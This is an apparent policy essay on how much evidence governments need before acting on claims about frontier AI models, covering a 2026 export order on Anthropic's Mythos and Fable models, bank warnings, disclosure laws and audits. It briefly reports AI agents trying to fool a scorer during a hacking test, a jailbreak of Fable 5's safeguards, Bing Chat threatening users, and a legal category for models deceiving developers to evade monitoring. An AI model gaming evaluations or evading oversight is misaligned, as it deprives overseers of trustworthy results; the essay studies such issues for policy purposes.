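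Officials had a much stronger case for acting on Fable 5 than on Mythos 5. A failure of Fable's safeguards was a reason to keep Fable from the public, but Mythos 5 was available only to approved users, some of whom already had access with fewer safeguards. The suspicions about the Korean company would explain why officials included Mythos 5, but so would a wish to stop everything until they understood the problem.

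### Whether the classified-systems claim explains the order

The popular explanation combines Warner's sentence with the test he was describing. The test could have influenced officials who never heard the sentence, so the two need separate rows in the table.

| Claim | Timing | Knowledge | Reliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's sentence | Met | Unknown | No evidence | Very unlikely |
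| The result of the NSA's test | Met | Likely at the NSA, unknown elsewhere | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Met | Met | Met | Probably met for Fable 5 |
| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Met | Met | Reported by anonymous sources | Unknown, perhaps met for Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos | Met | Met | Met | Probably met |

The test must have taken place before the 11 June hearing, since Rudd had already told Warner about it. Tom's Hardware gave the date of the hearing, the day before the order, as the date of the test, which made the timing look more significant than it was. Warner spoke and Jassy called Bessent on the same day, but the published accounts don't give the times, so Warner may not have spoken first.

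There is also no sign that the officials who made the decision had noticed Warner's remark, which attracted little attention for more than a week. They didn't need it, because anyone in the White House who wanted to know about the test could have asked the NSA and would have got a fuller account than one sentence from an opposition senator.

The test itself is a more likely cause of the order. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before Fable came out, and it reviewed Amazon's findings on the day of the order. People who had recently seen Mythos find flaws in classified systems within hours would probably take a jailbreak more seriously than others would. The test was also secret, which would explain why the letter gave no details.

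The letter's omission is weak evidence, though, because officials would also want to keep quiet about a jailbreak that still worked. Axios, Fox Business, and Herrera and Nolan reported the administration's reasons at length without mentioning a test on classified systems. The AP story covered both the test and the order but did not attribute the order to the test.

The scope of the order also suggests that the test was not the main reason for it. The NSA probably tested Mythos Preview, which the order did not restrict. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable, and a source close to the company said the government had not objected, although the test had very likely taken place by then. The fixes that ended the dispute are further evidence, because officials withdrew the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, and there is no report that the company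 made Mythos any worse at hacking. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, the test result would not have led to the order without the jailbreak.

Amazon's report meets the conditions best, but its effect is uncertain. If the NSA was already pressing for controls, an order might have come later even without Jassy's call, perhaps one that covered only Mythos.

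Other claims about Mythos helped cause the order. The jailbreak alarmed officials because of what they believed it would unlock, and much of that belief came from Anthropic. Sacks argued that Anthropic itself had called Mythos a "cyber weapon" that needed regulation, according to Coinlive, which took his post from another outlet. Whether or not Anthropic used those words, it had spent two months telling governments how well the model could hack, and outside tests had supported part of what it said. Officials therefore had better evidence that Mythos was dangerous than that Fable's safeguards had failed.

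On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the "technical evaluations and red team reports" that the department relied on for the order, and for the names of those who prepared them (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models have the same capability, and suggested a classified meeting if necessary. If those reports cover the NSA's test, it meets the reliance condition too, but the popular explanation of the order is wrong if they concern only the jailbreak.

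## How much evidence a government should have before it acts

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick wanted to see the evidence behind the export order. To judge it, they would also have needed some idea of how much evidence is enough, which people who work on AI policy disagree about. Some want solid evidence of a danger before a government imposes burdens on anyone. Others would act early if the harm could be severe and irreversible, or start with rules meant mainly to produce evidence.

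### The case for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises calls to wait for more evidence and quotes people who make them. One is Martin Casado, the investor who admitted that researchers had not solved the black-box problem. He wrote in 2024 that governments should regulate AI in new ways only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger that a technology adds to what people could already do. For example, a chatbot that repeats lock-picking instructions from a library book adds very little risk.

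Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in September 2024. He objected that it targeted harms nobody had yet observed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think it is meaningless to estimate the chance of disaster from human-level AI, because there is no past data to check such estimates against. They also reject the precautionary principle, which holds that a government should restrict an activity that might cause grave harm even before there is scientific proof that it does.

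The most careful version comes from 17 researchers, including Narayanan, Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li. They wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Under this approach, the evidence required depends on the size of the commitment, so governments can still take light measures on weak evidence. The position is also hard to dispute, because a heavy rule imposes burdens immediately but helps only if the danger is real and the rule fits it.

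Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of it and may have no duty to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could later use the record in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, often with industry money. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait a long time, even if the danger is real.

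They also compare three calls for more evidence, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress writing about AI in 2024. The similar wording doesn't show that the 2024 call was wrong, because people who were right that the evidence was poor would have used the same words. Both older examples concern dangers that turned out to be real, but someone could also collect examples in which calls for more evidence prevented a pointless rule.

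### The case for acting early

Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if the government can still act once it has that evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways it might lose that ability. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but a finished model can run on a few chips. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

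Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates Barnett cites. After three years, a job that once took 27,000 chips would need 1,000 at the lowest rate and less than one at the highest. A treaty that limited large training runs would then fail to cover smaller runs that could produce dangerous systems.

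Barnett advises governments to preserve the option of restraint now, because nobody may be able to recognise the last moment when restraint is possible, and considers the burden of doing so small. This is a better argument for tracking chips than for stopping research, and Barnett mostly uses it to support tracking. But Barnett concedes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same machinery as halting it, which won't reassure people who fear that officials will use whatever powers they have.

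Rapid progress also makes waiting riskier. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought models' hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then beat that trend. A regulator who spent a year gathering evidence would face capabilities nearly three times as great at the slower rate, and nearly six times as great at the faster one. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, accordingly called for "urgent action" on Mythos and the trend behind it.

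### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because governments learn about the risk through these rules. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

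They argue that the extra work should be modest because large developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these things. They also answer the objection that the information could lead to stricter rules, saying that this would happen because it persuaded people. The second answer is better, since the first does little for a small company that a badly drawn threshold catches by accident, a risk they call "practically negligible". Reports are also useless if nobody in government has the skill to read them.

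After his veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group that Li helped to lead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The government draws on developers' knowledge of their own systems, which nobody knows better, but also gives outsiders the means to check what developers report. Bommasani and Li had both signed the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence, which shows that someone can easily want strong evidence before heavy rules are imposed and still support light rules to collect it.

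The California Report on Frontier AI Policy takes a broad view of evidence, including models and historical comparisons that can support a prediction before any damage occurs. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63–83%, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. A government would have dismissed the researchers' projections if it had counted only observed harm or trusted the company's public statements without checking them.

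Good evidence about AI can go out of date quickly. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported, accurately at the time, that most experts thought models could not carry out multi-day projects on their own. Ten months later, AISI watched Mythos Preview attack vulnerable networks by itself, doing work that AISI said would take professionals days.

### A worked example

Suppose that a claim about a model, if true, implies a loss of 100. A restriction costs 5 and would prevent 80% of the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is true, the restriction saves $80p$ on average, so it is worthwhile when

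$$80p > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{5}{80} = 6.25\%.$$

If the claim has a 10% chance of being true, doing nothing loses 10 on average. Restricting loses 7, of which 5 comes from the restriction itself and 2 from the harm it fails to prevent. Restricting is therefore the better choice, even though the claim is probably false.

The threshold changes a lot when the estimates of harm change. Suppose the restriction still does 5 units of harm when the claim is true. When the claim is false, it might do only 1 unit of harm if officials can lift it as soon as they find out, or 20 if it takes useful tools away from people who defend computer networks.

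Officials could also run a short test before deciding. Suppose the test costs 0.5, confirms 90% of true claims, and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. Officials restrict only if the test confirms the claim, and because of the delay, the restriction can save 76 instead of 80.

| Situation | Test first above | Restrict at once above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | No test | 6.25% |
| A mistaken restriction costs 1 | No test | 1.3% |
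| A mistaken restriction costs 20 | No test | 21% |
| A short test is available | 1.6% | 26% |
| The test is available, but waiting halves the saving to 40 | 3.1% | 8.3% |

The option to test first gives officials reason to act on weaker evidence, but to want stronger evidence before they restrict. At a probability of 10%, testing first gains 5.4 on average over doing nothing, compared with 3 for restricting at once. But if the delay halves the saving, restricting at once is again the better choice at that probability. So people who agree about the strength of the evidence can choose different actions because they disagree about how soon the harm would come.

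Casado's point about marginal risk affects the size of the loss, not its probability. If attackers could use other models to cause 70 of the 100 in losses anyway, restricting this model can prevent at most 80% of the remaining 30, or 24. The threshold therefore rises to 5/24, or about 21%.

### When a story can claim any loss

The rule fails if the person making a claim also chooses the size of the loss. With a loss of 100 million instead of 100, the threshold falls to one in 16 million. Nobody could show that a frightening claim is less likely than that, so a government following the rule would have to act on all of them. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. The decision can also come to depend on which side claims the larger loss, because an opponent can say that the restriction itself will bring disaster, perhaps by leaving defenders without the model when a hostile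 country builds its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because past cases can't show whether a probability is one in 16 million or one in a billion. The worked example only requires judging whether a claim is nearer 5% or 30% likely, which someone can often do from similar cases, though this is harder for secondhand reports, as described earlier.

A partial remedy is to ask for the steps between the claim and the loss, so that people can investigate each one. For a model to bring down a country's payment system, attackers would have to get hold of it, find flaws in the right software, get past the banks' defences and do damage faster than the banks could repair it. If each step has a one in five chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.16%. That is too low to justify the restriction for a loss of 100, but a loss of 10,000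 would still justify it, because the threshold is then 0.0625%.

This remedy works badly for dangers without precedent, because the steps may not occur to anyone beforehand. Barnett would say these dangers matter most. But a government can't restrict everything that might conceal one, so unknown dangers are a better reason to keep options open and collect evidence than to impose any particular ban.

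### What banks heard in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five of the largest American banks. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar future models, and to take precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Other countries took similar steps within weeks.

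| Date | Country | What officials did | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | United States | Met bank chiefs privately | Know the risks and take precautions |
| 10 April | Canada | Met banks and other financial firms | Share information |
| 22 April | Britain | Discussed Mythos in a Bank of England group | The industry is "prepared" |
| 23 April | India | Two ministers met banks | Be vigilant and coordinate better |
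| 24 April | Japan | The finance minister met large banks and the stock exchange | The threat is "already upon us" |
| 30 April | Australia | The regulator wrote to every firm it supervises | Repair flaws faster |

Statements about the risk varied widely in tone. A person familiar with the Canadian meeting said it did not concern any active or imminent threat, and the bank regulator planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The following week, the governor of the Bank of Canada said that financial systems had to "come to grips" with the risks, but that nobody yet knew their full extent (Barchart's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to come to grips with AI risks*). Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported the British group's view that banks there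 were ready. A day later, India's finance minister called the threat "unprecedented", according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026).

On 7 April the public had little besides Anthropic's own account. The Anthropic launch statement described three repaired flaws, the OpenBSD and Linux ones and another in FFmpeg, a program that processes video. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. Their technical post added the more serious FreeBSD flaw, but they admitted that withholding the unrepaired flaws "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". None of the examples came from a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

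AISI's independent test came out about a week later. On 14 April, Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that it supported Anthropic's claims. The American and Canadian meetings therefore took place before any outside test was published, while officials in Britain, India, Japan and Australia could have read AISI's. However, the test did not establish how Mythos would perform against a well-defended bank.

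American officials may have known more, because Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with them before the launch. But evidence from a private briefing still comes from the developer. The government has not publicly said that it had tested Mythos itself by 7 April.

The number of countries that responded adds little to the evidence. Canada's meeting came three days after the American one. Japan's minister cited recent discussions at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). In Australia, APRA (2026) based most of its letter on a late-2025 review of large banks, insurers and pension funds and mentioned Mythos only briefly, so it would probably have written to them anyway.

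### Whether a warning needs less proof than a ban

A warning usually needs less proof than a ban because it costs less and leaves the decision to the people who receive it. If a warning costs 0.2 and would prevent 18 of the loss of 100, it is worthwhile above a probability of 1.1%. But that threshold depends on whether people can act on the warning. If the same warning would prevent only 2, the threshold rises to 10%, which is higher than for the restriction in the original example.

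Although Anthropic had kept nearly all the flaws secret, in April banks could still install updates faster and limit who had access to important systems. These steps would help against ordinary criminals even if the claims about Mythos were exaggerated. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were also testing the model themselves, The Star reported. Anthropic's account was detailed and partly checkable, which was enough to justify a warning even to someone who thought the main claims had only a 10% chance of being true.

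The evidence would have been weak grounds for a government ban on selling the model, but officials did not have to decide on a ban because Anthropic was already withholding the model. Hassett presented this as an agreement to wait "until our officials have figured everything out", whereas Anthropic said in its launch statement that it needed better safeguards first. The June export order cut off paying customers, so it needed stronger evidence than the April meetings did.

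Most of the regulators made similar distinctions. APRA proposed no additional requirements "at this stage", though it threatened enforcement against firms that managed AI risks badly under existing rules. On 29 April Canada's regulator named Mythos in an email to bank technology chiefs. An access-to-information request later made the email public (The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The regulator told Reuters that its focus was "not the technology itself" but how banks manage the risks of using it, according to GDN Online.

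Even a private warning has drawbacks. Ovais Rehman Shah, a law student at Cornell, points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that the 7 April meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers later break into one of the banks, shareholders could argue that its directors ignored a red flag, and regulators could argue that its security was unreasonable given the warning, but no document would show what Bessent and Powell had told the bank.

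Shah proposes that regulators say in advance what would justify such a meeting and give attendees a confidential written summary, which the board's risk committee would then have to consider. No court has ruled on the kind of liability Shah describes, so any estimate of its size is a guess. The summary would be worth having anyway, because it would take little effort to write and would make it harder for a briefing to change as people repeat it, as Rudd's did.

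### False alarms and missed warnings

A government can raise a false alarm by acting on a danger that doesn't exist, or miss a warning by failing to act on one that does. Unless it gets better evidence, it can make fewer of one error only by making more of the other. If a missed warning does 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, a policy of restricting at a 6.25% probability of danger will break even, although 15 of every 16 restrictions at that threshold will be false alarms. A single false alarm is therefore weak evidence that officials decided badly.

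People often miss warnings after a period in which nothing has gone wrong. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. If each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5% of the time, so the record could not rule out a very dangerous shuttle. Engineers' warnings about the design were better evidence than the successful flights.

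Internet security is another example. Researchers had described the internet's weaknesses for years before the Morris worm infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day in 1988. Bommasani and colleagues argue that by the time policymakers took the problem seriously, the insecure design was too well established to replace.

False alarms do their damage more gradually, by making people less willing to listen. Suppose that each one leads some banks to ignore the next warning, at an average future cost of 1.2. The warning that costs 0.2 and prevents 18 is then worthwhile when

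$$18p > 0.2 + 1.2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 7.3\%.$$

Without the loss of credibility, the threshold was 1.1%. The figures are invented, but they show that credibility can matter much more than the direct cost of a meeting. Officials who stay silent about a real danger also lose credibility, which brings the threshold back down.

The April warnings have held up fairly well as warnings about what Mythos could do, given the real flaws it went on to find and its results in AISI's later tests. They have much less support as predictions of a wave of attacks on banks, since the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not rise in the first half of the year. That may be because the danger was smaller than officials feared, because access was restricted, or because banks took precautions.

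Officials can protect their credibility by saying which kind of warning they are giving. The Canadian description, a discussion of risks with no imminent threat, would remain accurate if no attack ever came, whereas "already upon us" would be harder to defend after a year without one. Japan began to make its warning more precise. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) records a meeting on 14 May at which banks, technology suppliers and public bodies set out to agree on what the threat was.

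## Legal duties to report accurately and allow outside checks

The banks that received warnings in April 2026 had to take Anthropic's word for most of what Mythos could do. Rules can reduce that dependence by requiring developers to keep evidence for their claims, give it to a regulator, or let outsiders inspect it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for such rules. It argued that outsiders had no good way to tell whether AI companies followed their own published ethics principles. Air passengers, by comparison, trust a manufacturer because of the laws and institutions around it, not its advertising. The paper called for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. Unlike "We take safety seriously", the statement "No customer can use Heron 2 without its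 safeguards" meets this definition, because somebody could look for a customer who does.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 paper, proposed ten ways to make claims easier to check, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared incident reports and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Such measurement would have helped settle how DeepSeek trained its models if the company had adopted it. The proposals were mostly voluntary, and the paper acknowledged that checkable claims would not be enough without oversight bodies. By December 2026, some of the proposals had become law, while others were still promises.

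| Rule | What developers disclose, and to whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk reports to the public; incidents to a state office | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar reports; incidents to a state office | That office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
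| EU AI Act | Model documents and incidents to the EU's AI Office | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US securities law | Important facts to investors | Securities regulator, investors | Fines, damages, prison for fraud | In force |
| US consumer law | Evidence for advertising claims, if the regulator asks | Federal Trade Commission | Over $50,000 for each breach of an earlier order | In force |
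| June 2026 executive order | Early access to models, for the government | National Security Agency and others | None | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Safety controls, to an outside auditor | Auditor and company board | None | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |

### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include these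 summaries in a model card.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. This covers exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Heron 2's maker says its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and someone outside the company later shows that it can. The exemption would probably protect the company if its tests had been thorough, but not if its own engineers had reported the problem a week before the announcement.

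"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A developer would probably not break the ban by overstating a benchmark score or how much its model helps human hackers. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it does not cover the NSA's authorised test of Mythos.

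A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that companies will find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't leave the subject out of their compulsory reports, which limits the problem. But the objection is partly valid for interviews and blog posts, where staff often say more than the law requires. A lawyer reviewing a draft can remove a sentence without anyone outside the company knowing.

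Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident. Three are death or bodily injury from stolen model files, death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

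July's break-in at Hugging Face was serious enough to make headlines for months, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it under these definitions. The attack is not known to have injured anyone or done damage on that scale. It might count as the fourth kind of incident, because the agents tried to fool a scorer during a test of hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the scorer was part of a benchmark, not one of its controls.

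SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't cover employees who go to a newspaper. Whistleblower protection matters most for claims about failed tests, since people inside the company may be the only ones who know that the tests took place.

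### What the public learns from confidential reports

Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. From January 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

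This secrecy is reasonable because a public report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, and companies would probably be less candid if competitors could read their reports. But the annual report may not help much in checking any particular claim. If the office reviews four incidents at three companies, it can say almost nothing about any one incident without identifying the developer.

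State officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Giving policymakers this evidence is better than leaving it with the developer, but it could also produce more claims like Warner's. A lawmaker who has read a confidential report may describe it from memory at a hearing, and listeners will again have no text to check the description against.

### New York and the European Union

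New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the act's risk frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The definition of catastrophic risk is also the same, so the law has similar gaps. The main difference is in enforcement, where a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to write further rules. The department can use that power to require developers to report test conditions without waiting for the legislature.

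The December version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and let the attorney general, but not private citizens, sue over false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner, but the first account will contain more mistakes. Hugging Face's early guesses about who had attacked it were wrong, and a regulator who repeated a similar report on the fourth day would have spread the error. An early report is safer if the form separates what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects.

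The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and the break-in at Hugging Face fits that category much better than it fits California's definitions.

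Fortune (2026) reported in January that the code also asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access to those models. This helps evaluators who can't pay for large amounts of computing time, but it doesn't give them access to a developer's failed test runs.

The Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. The largest fine for a company with annual sales of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. But that provision concerns what a company tells the regulator. If a developer sends the Commission an accurate document and exaggerates in its press release, only the Commission will know that the release is exaggerated.

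### Exaggerated claims to investors and customers

Older American laws cover some of the claims that the AI laws miss, including "AI-washing," which means exaggerating what a product's AI does or claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused them of making false claims about their use of AI.

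In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. If so, the app did what customers saw it do, but the claim to investors was false because it left out the human workers.

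The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives customers some protection by acting against deceptive advertising, including factual claims that a company had no reasonable basis for when it made them. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss. An equivalent rule for frontier developers would require them to have evidence for every capability claim they publish, including claims unrelated to catastrophic risks.

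Securities law is especially strict when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over an important false statement in the registration document even if the company made it innocently. A developer such as Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares in 2026, therefore has much more reason to check a claim about its model's abilities in that document than in a blog post. Neither state AI law lets private citizens sue over false statements.

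These laws cover only some claims. Courts usually treat vague boasts such as "our most powerful model yet" as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. The laws protect customers and investors, so they mostly don't cover a claim that misleads a legislature without deceiving either group. However, a witness who knowingly lies to a congressional committee commits a crime.

### Government testing before release

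Governments can also test a model themselves. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review with classified benchmarks run by the NSA, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Reviewers can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

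Summaries of the order differ on when the 30 days end. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) describes a review before "a full public release", but Morrison Foerster and Mondaq describe one before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. For a model like Mythos, which partners received two months before the public version came out, the government's review would come much earlier under the second reading.

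The order creates no penalty for refusing to take part and rules out its use as a basis for compulsory licensing. Mondaq's account suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that declines risks scrutiny and a damaged reputation. The export order ten days later gave developers another reason to cooperate.

Officials and companies agreed on the framework's details at a White House meeting in early August, but the administration did not plan to publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that the unpublished details include which models the framework covers, its thresholds and the list of trusted partners. Only participating companies can see the rules, according to the AI Now Institute. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that its model has been through government review, and its customers would have no way to find out what the review required.

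CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks from hacking and biological or chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI published detailed results from its tests of DeepSeek's models, but not from the tests that led the government to let Fable 5 return.

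The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent because it has no legal power to demand access to a model, which gives it a reason to avoid annoying them. Its progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5 shows that voluntary testing can still produce unfavourable findings, but a developer with something to hide can refuse to take part.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the agreement's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

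*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

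The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor will "monitor model safety". The Accord gives the auditor the narrower job of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". A control can operate as intended and still be too weak. An auditor could also approve every control at a company whose advertisements exaggerate what its model can do, because checking advertisements is not part of the job.

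None of the four layers specifies which records an auditor may see or requires anyone to publish the findings. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said auditors would report back to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. An auditor's freedom to read records and publish findings will therefore depend on a contract with the company that pays for the audit. METR's investigators accepted such limits at OpenAI.

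The Accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it later audits. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a business that sells accredited audits and would gain from rules that keep unaccredited competitors out. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a second auditor, makes a similar case and adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors clearly stand to gain, but the Accord's text does contain the gap they describe.

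A more demanding design comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public material such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public a summary or a redacted version. To tell readers how much trust an audit deserves, they propose four levels of assurance:

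- **Level 1**, the best of current practice, still relies heavily on what the company says. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more access and covers the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

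An auditor hired under the Accord would presumably start near Level 1, so a clean report in 2027 should give people only limited reassurance. The report may also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 after about three months, and with 5.2 two months later. A thorough audit of Fable 5 might have appeared just as customers moved to 5.1.

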